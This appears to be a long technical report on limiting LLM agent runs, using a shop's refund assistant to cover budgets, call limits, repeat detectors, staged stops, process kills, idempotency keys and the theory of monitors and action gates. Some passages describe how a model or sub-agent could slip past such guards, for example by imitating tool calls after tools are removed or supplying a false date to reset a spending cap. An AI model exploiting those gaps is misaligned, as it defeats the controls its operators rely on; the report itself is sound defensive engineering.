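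A budget in money also has to allow for the next call, whose cost depends on how long the answer turns out to be. TokenOps assumes the longest answer the settings permit. Suppose a run has 5 cents left and its next call will read 20,000 tokens. At 2 euros per million tokens, the input costs 4 cents. If output costs 10 euros per million, the remaining cent pays for 1,000 tokens. The guard can cap the answer at that length or refuse the call.

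Reading a shared ledger before every call adds network delay. To avoid this, TokenOps by default reads a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after the call. Simultaneous calls can therefore overrun the budget before the ledger is updated.

Separate limits for sub-agents are still useful under a shared budget, because a stuck sub-agent can otherwise use up the calls that the main agent needs for its answer. A monthly cap on the model provider account is useful too, but it covers all runs together, so one stuck run could use most of the month's allowance.

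Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials with two kinds of agent. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents per run, and the share of runs that finished successfully within the spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. This evidence is limited because the trials were few, Microsoft built the system it was testing, and the system enforces the spending cap. TokenOps does not check whether an answer is correct, so the figures can't show whether the cheaper runs were as useful.

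### Limits per run and per thread

LangChain's ready-made limiters can count model calls or tool calls within one run or across a whole thread. Neither has a default limit. The count for a run limit resets with each new user message, while the count for a thread limit continues through the conversation. A thread limit on tool calls requires a checkpointer to keep the count between runs.

For the refund assistant, a run limit of 3 on `issue_refund` covers the first business rule. A run limit on model calls stops a single run that gets stuck, but not the loop of automatic email replies, because each run in that loop has a fresh allowance. A thread limit would end the loop only if all the emails belong to the same thread.

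Thread limits can also lock out legitimate customers. With a limit of 50 model calls per thread, a customer whose questions each take five calls is locked out after ten questions, even if they are months apart. A daily limit per customer is often better, but it requires a record outside the graph.

The limit of 200 euros per customer per day also needs such a record, because LangChain's tool limiter counts only calls, and one call can refund any amount.

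Automatic restarts of failed runs raise a similar problem, since each restart gets a new allowance. The developer can avoid this by giving each complaint an identifier that stays the same across restarts and counting usage against that identifier.

### Setting the numbers from successful runs

Some limits are business decisions. The shop allows three refunds per run because it doesn't want to pay more without a review, and it should keep that number even if some good runs would exceed it. Limits on model calls, tokens and seconds, however, should stop unsuccessful runs without interrupting successful ones, so the developer needs to know what successful runs use.

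A reasonable way to set the limit is to run the agent on realistic tasks with a generous initial limit, decide which runs succeeded, and count the calls those runs made. The initial limit must be generous because a strict one would end long runs before they could succeed, and the data would then make the strict limit look harmless. A run must count as successful only if it solved the customer's problem, since an agent can finish normally with a wrong answer.

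Suppose the shop has 10,000 successful runs and compares three limits, using the token growth from the earlier example:

| Limit on model calls | Successful runs it would have ended | Input tokens of a run that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 58,000 |
| 12 | 20 | 123,000 |
| 24 | 2 | 462,000 |

If an employee has to finish each interrupted case at a cost of 5 euros, raising the limit from 12 to 24 saves 18 × 5 = 90 euros. But each stuck run reads another 339,000 tokens, which cost about 68 cents at 2 euros per million. The higher limit is cheaper unless more than about 130 runs get stuck for every 10,000 that succeed. This calculation leaves out the cost of output and the customer's longer wait.

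In this example, ending a good run costs more than letting a bad one continue for another dozen calls. The balance would change if the model were more expensive or if the agent's actions did damage on every pass. Besides taking up an employee's time, an interrupted run can leave work half done. If the guard ends a run after the refund but before the confirmation email, the customer may complain again. Microsoft makes stopping a last resort for this reason. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer from what it already has.

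The limit should also be higher than the longest successful run in the sample, especially if the sample is small. If a developer observes 50 successful runs and sets the limit at the length of the longest, a new run of the same kind has up to a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it, because each of the 51 runs is equally likely to be the longest. At 10,000 runs a day, that could mean almost 200 interruptions. Changing the model or prompt can alter the number of calls, so the developer should measure again after each change.

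### Detecting repeated calls

A run with a limit of 24 model calls can waste most of them on the same lookup. A repeat detector is meant to end such a run earlier. It records the name and arguments of each tool call and raises an alarm if the same combination appears too often. TokenOps has a detector that checks whether both the action and its result repeat. It first adds a correction to the conversation, then stops the run if the repetition continues.

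A model might look up order `1182` and then `#1182`, which are the same order written differently. The detector can catch this repeat if it first converts arguments to a standard form. A detector that compares only consecutive calls also misses a model that alternates between two lookups, so counting repeats within the last ten or twenty calls is better. If results contain the current time, no two will match unless the detector ignores that field.

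A repeat detector saves money in some runs, but it can't replace the limit on calls, because the model writes the arguments and can always produce a variation that the detector doesn't recognise. For example, a search agent can keep rephrasing its query indefinitely.

A repetition detector can also end good runs. Step repetition was common even in the successful investigations mentioned in the previous section. Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has changed, is particularly hard for a detector to handle. Suppose the payment provider needs ten minutes to process a refund, and the assistant calls `lookup_order` once a minute. The first nine results are "pending" and the tenth is "paid". A detector that allows three identical calls would stop this run well before it succeeds. Comparing results as well as arguments doesn't help, because the "pending" results are identical too.

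The developer could give `lookup_order` a higher allowance, with a minimum wait between calls, but moving the polling into ordinary code is usually better. A tool could check the order once a minute and return when the status changes or fifteen minutes have passed. The node's time limit would have to allow for the wait, but the model would request the tool once instead of ten times.

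## Stopping a run that has reached its limit

When a count reaches its limit, the guard has to act by raising an error, jumping to the end of the graph, or blocking the call and letting the run continue. Blocking alone does not force the run to end, because the model can keep requesting tools.

### What LangChain's limiters do by default

LangChain's two ready-made limiters have different defaults. According to LangChain, the tool-call limiter defaults to `continue`, which answers each excess call with an error message and lets the model decide when to end the run. The model-call limiter defaults to `end`, which, according to LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, jumps to the end of the agent's execution and adds an artificial AI message about the limit. Both limiters can raise an error instead, and the tool-call limiter also offers `end`.

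Suppose the model requests five refunds of 80 euros in one reply, and `issue_refund` has a run limit of 3:

| Setting | Refunds paid | How the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| `continue` | three | when the model replies without a tool call, or when another limit ends it |
| `end` | none | immediately, with a message about the limit |
| `error` | none | immediately, with an exception |

With `continue`, the three refunds stay within the limit of three, but they total 240 euros, which breaks the shop's daily rule. `continue` still suits a business rule like this one, because the model can then tell the customer that an employee has to approve the rest. It needs a model-call limit as well, in case the model keeps requesting a fourth refund.

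LangChain's documentation is inconsistent about what `end` does when the same reply also calls another tool, such as one that sends email. The guide lists a `NotImplementedError` for this case, as did the Python reference in February 2026. According to the current Python reference, the limiter skips the email, adds a message explaining why, and ends the run. The guide therefore fits older Python releases. The JavaScript documentation for version 1.4.0 still lists the error. The changelog doesn't name the Python release that made the change, so developers can check their installed version by testing it on a reply with two different tool calls.

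The choice of exit also affects the calling program. After `end`, the run returns normally, so a program that checks only for exceptions will record a success. An exception is harder to overlook, but any code between the limiter and the calling program can catch it. For example, LangChain's tool-retry add-on makes up to three attempts when a tool fails, and its tool-error add-on can turn exceptions into messages for the model. If the shop runs a sub-agent as a tool, these add-ons could restart the sub-agent after a limit error or hide the error from the calling program. The developer should exempt limit errors from both add-ons, and the guard should record why each run stopped in storage outside the graph.

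### Keeping partial results

A refund assistant may have found the order, paid the refund and drafted half an answer by the time its run reaches the limit. LangGraph's `RemainingSteps` value gives nodes the number of supersteps left before the recursion limit, and a routing function can read it and switch to a shorter path in time. If the assistant still needs an answer, a review and a closing node, it has to switch while at least four supersteps remain, one for each of those and one for the scheduler's final check. `RemainingSteps` doesn't cover other limits, so a run can spend all its money with hundreds of supersteps left.

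Streaming is another way to keep results, because the calling program receives updates while the graph runs and still has them if a later step raises an error. The program should hold back draft answers, though, or the customer may read one that the review then rejects.

With a checkpointer, the program can also load the last checkpoint after an error and show an employee how far the run got. But that checkpoint may omit actions the run has already taken. LangChain explains that when a node attempt fails, LangGraph discards what the attempt wrote to the state but does not undo payments or emails. If the `tools` node pays a refund and then crashes while sending the email, the customer has the money but the last checkpoint does not include the refund.

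### The turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents without defining a graph, runs the usual loop of model and tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error if the loop runs for more than `max_turns` turns. The error ends the run, but the developer still has to decide what the customer sees.

In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports catching this error but finding no way to retrieve the last tool result. Another attempt raised the same error. However, OpenAI's reference lists a `run_data` field on the SDK's exceptions that can hold the items the run produced and the model's raw responses. The field starts out empty, so the program should check it before using it.

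Since version 0.8.0, dated 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), developers can also avoid the exception by registering a function that returns a prepared final answer when the run reaches `max_turns`. In OpenAI's example, the answer is a message to the user that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit. The function doesn't need to call the model, so the run ends even if the model caused it to get stuck. The `include_in_history` setting determines whether the prepared answer is added to the conversation, where the model would read it in later runs.

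A turn limit can also conceal the original problem. According to OpenAI, before version 0.15.0 the SDK could keep retrying until it hit `max_turns` if a model refused a request that required an answer in a fixed format. The developer then saw an error about too many turns, when the cause was a refusal. Version 0.15.0 raises a separate error for refusals. Version 0.16.0, released a week later, added the option `max_turns=None`, which switches the limit off, so a developer who uses it needs another bound on the loop.

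### A staged stop for the refund assistant

Stopping a run abruptly can leave the customer without an answer, but the model may keep going if it is only asked to finish. The refund assistant's guard can therefore ask first, then use stronger measures if the run continues. The limits below are examples; the shop would set its own from successful runs, as described in the previous section.

| Limit reached | What happens | What this stage depends on |
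|---|---|---|
| 10 model calls | the guard removes the tools and asks for a closing answer | a usable reply from the model |
| 12 model calls | the guard jumps to a closing node, which leads to END | a correct count, and a current node that returns |
| 200 supersteps | LangGraph raises an error | a current superstep that finishes |
| 10 minutes | another process cancels the run and kills it if necessary | a separate clock and the operating system |

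The count of model calls includes those made by `review`. To enforce the limit of 12, every routing function in the graph passes its choice through a short check:

```python
def check(next_node, complaint):
    if next_node in ("model", "review"):
        if calls_used(complaint) >= 12:
            return "close"
    return next_node
```

The `close` node makes no model calls. It reads the shop's payment records and fills in a prepared message, such as "We have refunded 40 euros for the kettle. An employee will reply to the rest of your message."

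Suppose a run has used ten calls, and the last one requested a lookup. After the lookup, the eleventh call is made without tools, and the model drafts an answer. The twelfth call reviews the draft. If the draft passes, the customer gets a normal answer. If it fails, the check sends the run to `close`.

If the tenth call produced a draft, the review takes the eleventh. If the draft is rejected, rewriting it takes the twelfth. That leaves no call for a second review, so `close` sends the prepared message and saves the unreviewed draft for an employee.

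Even after the tools are removed from its input, the model can still make a tool call by imitating earlier ones in the conversation. From the eleventh call onward, the guard therefore has to refuse any tool call it receives and add a result for each one. LangChain points out that providers such as Google Gemini reject a history in which the numbers of calls and results don't match, so one unanswered call could make the next run on the thread fail.

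With these stages, the run can last at most 23 supersteps: ten rounds of `model` and `tools`, one closing answer, one review and one visit to `close`. It should therefore never reach the limit of 200. If the error does occur, the call counter has probably failed, or somebody has added a loop that bypasses it. The developer has to set the 200 explicitly, since LangGraph's Python default is far higher.

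### When a node never returns

If `issue_refund` waits indefinitely for a reply from the payment provider, the superstep never ends, as with the loop inside NVIDIA's node. The run could stay at superstep 4 all night without reaching any limit on calls or steps.

The program can interrupt the node only if the node's code allows it. Python's asyncio has to wait until the code hands back control at an `await`. It then raises an exception inside the node, but the node can catch the exception and carry on, for example with a bare `except:` that its developer wrote to handle network errors.

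LangGraph's node timeouts, introduced in version 1.2, rely on this mechanism. They are allowed only on asynchronous nodes, and LangGraph rejects any other node with a timeout when it compiles the graph. For code that blocks, such as an ordinary network request, LangChain suggests `asyncio.to_thread`, which runs the code in a separate thread. The timeout can end the node's wait, but Python has no safe way to kill the thread, so the payment request keeps running in the background.

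This is dangerous when combined with retries. By default, a timeout counts as a retryable error and a retry policy makes up to three attempts. The second attempt may send a refund while the first request is still on its way. The JavaScript version has a similar problem. According to LangChain, LangGraph can't interrupt a node that ignores its abort signal and blocks, though it raises the timeout error and discards what the node writes. The same caution applies to OpenAI's SDK because, according to its *Release process/changelog*, synchronous function tools have run in worker threads since version 0.8.0.

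LangGraph 1.2 also introduced a graceful shutdown. When another part of the program calls `request_drain()`, LangGraph stops the run after the current superstep and saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume. This works well when a server has to restart. According to LangChain, the request doesn't cancel work already running, so it doesn't help with a stuck node.

For the ten-minute limit, the shop can run each complaint in its own process and have a supervisor, a small separate program, watch the clock:

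1. At 9 minutes 40 seconds, the supervisor sends SIGTERM, the operating system's request to end a process. The process responds by calling `request_drain()`.
2. If the current superstep finishes within 20 seconds, LangGraph saves a checkpoint and the process exits.
3. At 10 minutes, the supervisor sends SIGKILL to a process that is still running. The program can't catch or ignore this signal.

Only the last step can stop a node that blocks the event loop, a thread that won't finish, or code that suppresses cancellation. Each run needs its own process for this step, since otherwise the supervisor would also kill other customers' runs. If the node has started other processes, the supervisor has to kill those too.

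A developer can also have an outside system enforce the time limit. In an example from Temporal, a LangGraph node runs as a Temporal activity with a limit of ten seconds from start to finish. But no timeout on the shop's side can stop work that has already reached the payment provider.

### Sub-agents that keep running

Sub-agents create the same problem inside the shop's own system. Killing the refund assistant's process also ends any sub-agent running in that process, but a sub-agent on another server may keep running. According to LangChain, versions of its Deep Agents package from 0.5.0 onward can start sub-agents as background tasks on a separate deployment. The changelog doesn't describe what happens to them when the main run stops, so the guard should be designed on the assumption that they continue.

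The guard can save an identifier for each sub-agent it starts and use these to cancel the sub-agents one by one. If all agents share one budget for the complaint, the guard can also close that budget. A sub-agent that missed the cancellation then fails at its next model call, although it can still finish a call already in progress. Closing the budget should also block tool calls, or the sub-agent might still issue a refund requested in its last model reply.

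Sub-agents built as subgraphs (graphs that run inside a node) need their own timeouts. LangChain lets a developer set default timeouts and retries for a whole graph, but subgraphs don't inherit them. If the refund assistant has a default timeout of 30 seconds, the nodes in its manual-search subgraph still have no timeout of their own.

### A refund in flight

If the supervisor kills a run just after `issue_refund` has sent a request for 40 euros, the provider may have paid the money, rejected the request or never received it. LangChain recommends treating the outcome as unknown when there is no confirmation, and checking the status with the provider before doing anything else. The guard should also report the outcome to the model as unknown. If it reports the refund as "cancelled", the next run may pay it again.

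An idempotency key makes it safer to repeat a request. The shop sends an identifier with the refund, and if the provider has already received that identifier, it doesn't pay again. This works only if the provider supports such keys and stores them for long enough, and if the repeated request uses the same key. If the node generates a random key and stops before returning, LangGraph never saves the key, so the next attempt generates another one and the provider treats the request as a new refund.

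The key should therefore come from data that the system saved before the request. The identifier of the model's tool call may look suitable, because the checkpoint after `model` already contains it. It works if the run resumes from that checkpoint and repeats the same tool call. But if a new run starts, the model writes a new tool call with a new identifier, and the customer may get the money twice. A key made from the complaint, the order and the item stays the same in both cases:

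```
complaint-731/order-1182/kettle
```

If the shop later wants to make a second partial refund for the kettle, it has to add a number to the key. Ordinary code should assign that number, because a model that could choose it could turn any repeat into a new refund.

If no suitable identifier exists, the developer can generate one in an earlier node. LangChain recommends "sync" durability for this pattern, so that LangGraph saves the checkpoint before the payment node starts.

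Some half-finished jobs need a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier effect. If the refund went through but the email didn't, the shop can send the confirmation from ordinary code. If the email promised a refund that the provider rejected, the shop has to send a correction or make the payment another way. LangGraph's error handlers can start such actions after a node has failed and used up its retries. They can't run after a SIGKILL, because the process that would run them no longer exists. They also don't cover the recursion limit, because the scheduler raises that error outside any node.

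The shop therefore also needs a cleanup job outside the graph. `issue_refund` records each refund as "requested" before it contacts the provider, and as "paid" or "rejected" once it receives the outcome. Every few minutes, the cleanup job finds refunds still marked "requested", checks their status with the provider, and sends the missing email or opens a case for an employee. The job can crash too, so its actions must be safe to repeat.

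### Resuming without resetting the limit

After a graceful shutdown, the program can resume the run by invoking the graph again on the same thread. This report counts that as a new run, so per-run limits start again. If the first run made 11 of its 12 model calls, the resumed run may make another 12, so a restart script can undo this limit too.

With the staged stop, the resumed run gets only the one remaining call, because `calls_used` counts calls per complaint. The supervisor should also save the time used on each complaint, or every restart will get ten new minutes.

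The restart script must also check why the run stopped. After a crash or a server restart, it can resume the run with the remaining budget. If the run hit a limit, the script should leave it stopped and notify an employee, since rerunning the job with the same inputs will often hit the limit again.

Retry policies inside the graph need the same distinction. LangGraph by default retries a node after any exception outside a list of exempt types, such as `ValueError` and `RuntimeError`. If the guard raises its own type of error, the developer has to exempt it:

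```python
def should_retry(error):
    if isinstance(error, LimitReached):
        return False
    return default_retry_on(error)
```

Sometimes a stopped run should get more budget, for instance when the payment provider was down and the model used several calls to find that out. An employee can approve the increase after seeing what the run has done and why it stopped. The employee should specify the amount, such as six more model calls for this complaint, and the system should record who approved it. The refund limits should stay the same, because needing more calls to write an answer doesn't justify paying out more money.

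The shop can also automate the decision with a fixed rule, such as allowing six extra calls, once per complaint, after a confirmed outage, which keeps the total at 18. The model may explain in its answer why it needs more calls, but it can't have a tool that grants them, or the limit would depend on model output again. A new message from the customer shouldn't refill the budget for the same complaint either, or the customer could keep a stuck job going by repeatedly writing "please try again".

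## Which rules a guard can enforce

The refund assistant's guard can limit a run to 12 model calls, but it can't guarantee that every customer eventually gets an answer if all it can do is refuse actions. The two rules differ in form, and computer scientists described this difference long before language model agents existed. Developers can use it to judge whether a gate can enforce a rule before they write any code, and often to see how to rewrite a rule that a gate can't enforce.

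### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "At most 12 model calls" is a safety property, because a thirteenth call breaks it permanently. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No finite wait breaks it, because the answer could still arrive later.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that ends repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of such sequences. For a property P:

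```
safety:    if an execution s is not in P, then for some i,
           no continuation of the first i states of s is in P
liveness:  every finite sequence of states has a continuation in P
```

Here are some rules for the refund assistant:

| Rule | Kind | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| at most 12 model calls | safety | at the thirteenth call |
| at most 200 euros per customer per day | safety | at the refund that takes the total above 200 |
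| no email after the customer revokes access | safety | at the first email after the revocation |
| every customer eventually gets an answer | liveness | never |
| every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation | liveness | never |
| the run eventually ends | liveness | never |

A guard can't directly enforce "eventually ends", the rule in the last row, so it enforces a stricter rule, such as a maximum number of steps. This is why the earlier sections relied on numbers.

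Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the customer gets an answer that has passed review" combines "no answer goes out before the review approves it" with "an answer eventually goes out". A gate can enforce only the first part, so the developer has to arrange for the second some other way.

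### What a deadline changes

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The rule "every customer gets an answer within ten minutes" is broken as soon as ten minutes pass without an answer.

That is necessary for enforcement, but not sufficient. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule of the same form, that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

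But the rule in steps may be worth little to the customer. Suppose the refund assistant may not take a 24th superstep unless it has sent an answer. A guard that ends every unanswered run after 23 supersteps enforces this perfectly, and the customer hears nothing. The shop gets closer to what it wants with two separate provisions:

- The run starts no model call or tool call after nine minutes.
- At nine minutes, ordinary code sends a prepared message if the customer has no answer yet.

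The gate can refuse calls, so it can enforce a rule that forbids an action. A rule that requires an action needs code that performs it, like the `close` node in the staged stop, and that code can still fail, for example if the email service is down.

### Monitors that stop the program

Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and end the program when its next step would break a rule, including firewalls and the access checks in operating systems. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, but no information about later steps or what the program would have done with a different input.

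Schneider derived from this that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor may accept a history only if that history is acceptable as it stands. The monitor must also reject every violation after a finite number of steps. Any rule enforced under these two conditions is a safety property. However, some safety properties, such as the rule about seconds, cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind.

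Basin et al. (2012) later refined this setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The refund assistant's guard, for instance, can prevent a refund but can only observe a customer revoking access.

Schneider describes the rules themselves as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The refund assistant's rule about revoked access has the same structure:

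```
active   ->  revoked    when the customer revokes access
active   ->  active     on any other step
revoked  ->  revoked    on any step except an email to the customer
```

The monitor runs this automaton alongside the program. If the program is about to send an email while the automaton is in the state `revoked`, the monitor finds no matching transition in the list and ends the program.

Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. The shop can therefore keep separate small automata for refunds, emails and model calls, which are easier to check than one large automaton.

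How well an automaton enforces a rule depends on how it defines a step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. If the payment provider emails a receipt with every refund, then `issue_refund` also sends email, and a rule that names only `send_email` does not cover it.

Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, because no single run can comply with them or break them. Suppose the shop keeps a list of customers it suspects of fraud, and the assistant's emails must not reveal who is on it. A polite refusal reveals something if customers who aren't on the list get a different reply. To check the email, a monitor would have to compare it with emails from runs that never took place. For such information-flow rules, Schneider proposes enforcing a stricter rule that implies the desired one.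 Here, the shop could forbid the assistant to read the list.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. These monitors, called edit automata, can hold an action back by suppressing it and release it later by inserting it.

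An edit automaton can enforce some liveness properties by suppressing actions and inserting them later. To enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", it suppresses each payment and stores it. When the program issues the confirmation, the automaton inserts the stored payment and then lets the confirmation through. If the program never issues the confirmation, the payment never goes through, so the rule still holds.

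The method works only if the guard can delay an action. While the refund assistant's guard holds back a refund, `issue_refund` has no result to return, but the model may need the provider's reference number to write the confirmation.

### A gate for actions that can't be undone

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint, applies this theory to agents that use tools. It models an action gate that can allow, block or replace each proposed action. The gate's decision depends on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action with its data, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address is on an approved list.

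Ray defines two requirements for a gate:

- It is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is transparent if it changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply with the rule.

Ray calls a gate effective if it is both sound and transparent. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

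Ray's first theorem applies to gates that always get correct answers to their questions. Such a gate can effectively enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise every permitted history. The memory consists of a finite set of states, a few stored values, and counters. The theorem excludes only the rule that no run can satisfy. When a language model supplies the answers, for example on whether an email contains personal data, they can be wrong, and the gate's error rates have to be measured.

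One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the history with an automaton like Schneider's and blocks exactly the actions that would lead to a forbidden state. It is sound because no forbidden state ever occurs, and transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action the gate would block.

For the other direction, suppose that the rule is not a safety property but some gate enforces it effectively. Then there is an infinite sequence of actions that breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of it could still continue in a compliant way. Let the agent propose this sequence one action at a time:

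1. When the first action arrives, the agent might be at the start of a compliant run, so a transparent gate has to allow it.
2. The same holds for the second action, and for every action after it.
3. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound.

Ray also shows that making some of the gate's decisions at random doesn't avoid this. Replacing a refused action with another one doesn't make more rules enforceable either, but it can make the refusal less disruptive. For example, the gate could replace an excessive refund with a request for an employee's approval.

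### A payment and its confirmation

Ray uses the rule about payments and confirmations to show that such gates can enforce strictly less than edit automata. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately whether to allow it. If the agent is going to send the confirmation next, transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. But the agent may never send the confirmation, and by then the payment has already been made. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it can't treat them differently.

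The result depends on a strict definition of transparency, under which the effects must match the proposals at every step. A gate that held the refund back until the email was ready would count as altering a compliant run, even if the customer noticed no difference. Ray acknowledges that the two kinds of monitor work under different assumptions about delay. For the shop, the practical question is whether a refund can wait a few seconds. It usually can, which leaves several ways to get most of the original rule:

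- The developer can replace the two tools with one that takes both the refund and the text of the confirmation. Ordinary code then pays the money and sends the email. A crash between the two is still possible, so the shop still needs its cleanup job.
- The gate can require the email first, with wording such as "we are about to refund 40 euros". "No refund without an earlier notice" is a safety property, although the notice is wrong if the provider then rejects the refund.
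- After a refund, the gate can refuse every tool call except the confirmation to that customer.

The last option follows an example in Schneider's paper, in which a seller who has been paid may do nothing except deliver the service. Schneider notes that this doesn't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop. Likewise, the assistant can end its run without sending the confirmation. But it can't issue a second refund while the first is unconfirmed, so each run leaves at most one customer without an email. This holds if the gate handles parallel tool calls one at a time.

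### The 200-euro cap as a set of counters

The shop's daily cap is a safety property, and Ray's running example contains almost the same rule. The gate keeps one counter for each combination of customer and day. It starts at zero and records how much the shop has refunded to that customer on that day:

```
allow the refund if  spent[customer, day] + amount <= 200
```

If the gate allows the refund, it adds the amount to the counter. For a customer who asks for several refunds, this gives:

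| When | Refund requested | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 60 | 0 | allow | 60 |
| Monday morning | 60 | 60 | allow | 120 |
| Monday morning | 60 | 120 | allow | 180 |
| Monday afternoon | 60 | 180 | block | 180 |
| Monday afternoon | 20 | 180 | allow | 200 |
| Tuesday morning | 60 | 0 | allow | 60 |

The afternoon requests belong to a new run, but they use the same counter because the key contains the customer and the day, not the run. On Tuesday, the gate uses a new key, whose counter starts at zero, instead of resetting the old counter.

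The date has to come from a clock the shop trusts. If the model could supply it, the model could get a new 200-euro limit by writing a different date. The gate also has to reject negative amounts, since a "refund" of −100 euros would lower the counter and allow another 100 euros in refunds. The next section covers how to store and update the counter safely when several runs use it at once.

If a 200-euro daily cap on refunds resets at midnight, a customer can receive 200 euros at 23:59 and another 200 two minutes later. The shop could instead limit refunds over the past 24 hours, but then the total falls whenever an old refund drops out of that window. It is simpler to keep the fixed 24-hour days and lower the cap to 100 euros. Any 24-hour period overlaps at most two of those days, so the total within it can't exceed 200 euros.

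### Checking whether a rule ever blocks anything

Suppose an employee writes a rule that blocks refunds "above 200 euros and below 50 euros", meaning "or". No refund meets both conditions, so the rule never blocks anything, and the employee may not notice until the money has been paid out. A program that reads a rule and reports whether any sequence of actions could trigger it would help.

For some rule languages, no program can tell for every rule whether it will ever block an action. Ray proves that this problem is undecidable for rules with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Given a program, one can write a rule whose counters carry out one of its instructions with each action, and which forbids the action that would make the program halt. The rule therefore blocks an action if and only if the program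 halts. A checker that worked for every rule could then determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

The gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to update the counters as actions arrive. A developer may also be able to analyse a particular rule by hand. The theorem rules out only a general checker for the whole language.

Ray also describes a more limited language for which a checker does exist. Its main restrictions are these:

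- Counters only go up.
- An action names one key, such as a customer and day, and the rule for that key uses only that key's counters.
- A rule compares a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number and never with another counter.

The language also allows a fixed set of overall counters, such as one for all model calls. The language can express spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "no email after access is revoked".

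Two simplifications make the checker possible. First, it doesn't have to distinguish between values above the cap. With a cap of 200 euros and whole-euro amounts, a counter at 201 behaves like one at 5,000 because neither can fall back below the cap, so the checker needs only the 202 values from 0 to 201. Second, customers don't affect one another's counters, so if any sequence of actions can exceed the cap, a sequence with a single customer can too. The checker therefore examines one customer instead of millions.

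The remaining search is finite, and Ray shows that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The search may still take exponentially long in the worst case. At runtime, the gate only looks up one key and updates its counters.

The ban on comparing counters applies even when both counters only rise. "Refunds to a customer must never exceed the customer's purchases" compares two such totals, but their difference can rise and fall. Checking whether the totals are equal is the same as checking whether that difference is zero, so comparisons bring back the undecidable case. The shop can often avoid the comparison by using a separate refund cap for each order, which ordinary code checks against the price.

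These results rest on written proofs in a single-author preprint. Ray also provides a script that compares the simplified counters with the real ones for caps up to three and sequences of up to five actions, and describes it as a regression check rather than a mechanised proof. The central arguments are short enough for a careful reader to follow and build on established results about automata.

### Counters that only rise

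Rising counters are also a good choice for a shop that never runs a checker. If a bug adds the same refund twice, the gate refuses too much, and a customer complains. With a counter that can also go down, a bug could subtract the same rejected refund twice. The gate would then allow too much, and the shop may not find out for months.

Several features from the earlier sections fit this pattern. Instead of storing the number of model calls remaining, the system can store the number used, which rises toward a fixed limit. When an employee approves six more calls for a complaint, the system can raise the limit from 12 to 18 and leave the count unchanged.

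The disadvantage is that the gate refuses some permitted refunds. If the provider rejects a refund of 40 euros after the gate has counted it, those 40 euros stay on the counter until the next day. An employee can handle the wrongly refused refunds if they are rare. If they are common, the shop may prefer to subtract confirmed rejections from the counter and record each one so that it isn't subtracted twice.

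### When the gate refuses everything

Rules that are reasonable separately can together leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose one rule forbids every tool call after a refund except a confirmation email, and another forbids that email once the customer has revoked access. If the customer revokes access just after the money goes out, the agent can't make any tool call.

From then on, no tool call can break a rule, but the language model can keep requesting the email, as with the refused lookups in the first section. Ray's soundness result doesn't cover this problem, because its formal model treats a blocked action as one with no external effect. Ray states that it leaves out retries, delays and changes to the agent's memory, so a gate that blocks forever still counts as sound.

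In his paper, Schneider asks why a monitor shouldn't notify the program of a violation and let it try something else. He answers that a monitor required to do this could enforce fewer rules. For example, it could not enforce a limit on steps, because a program that continues after every notice keeps taking steps.

The guard therefore also needs limits on model calls and supersteps that end the run, as in the staged stop. In the revoked-access case, the guard can act sooner. If ordinary code detects that the rules permit no further tool call, it can go straight to `close` and leave the confirmation to an employee.

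## Checking and counting actions before they run

An action gate may only need to check the arguments of a `lookup_order` call, but for `issue_refund` it also has to count the calls. A check that is correct for one refund can fail when several arrive at once.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer's kettle arrived broken, and the model requests a refund of 40 euros for it on order `#1182`. The gate handles the call in seven steps:

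1. It parses the arguments. The amount must be a positive number with at most two decimals, and `#1182` becomes `1182`.
2. It looks up trusted facts. The customer's identity comes from the login session, the date from the shop's clock, and the price and payment method from the order database. The model may have copied its own version of these facts from a customer's email.
3. It evaluates the rules that need no count. The order must belong to this customer, and the refund must not exceed the price paid.
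4. It reserves budget, here one of the run's three refunds and 40 of the customer's 200 euros for the day.
5. It sends the refund to the payment provider with an idempotency key.
6. It records whether the provider paid or rejected the refund.
7. It answers the model with a result for this tool call.

In code, this looks roughly as follows:

```python
def refund_gate(call, run):
    try:
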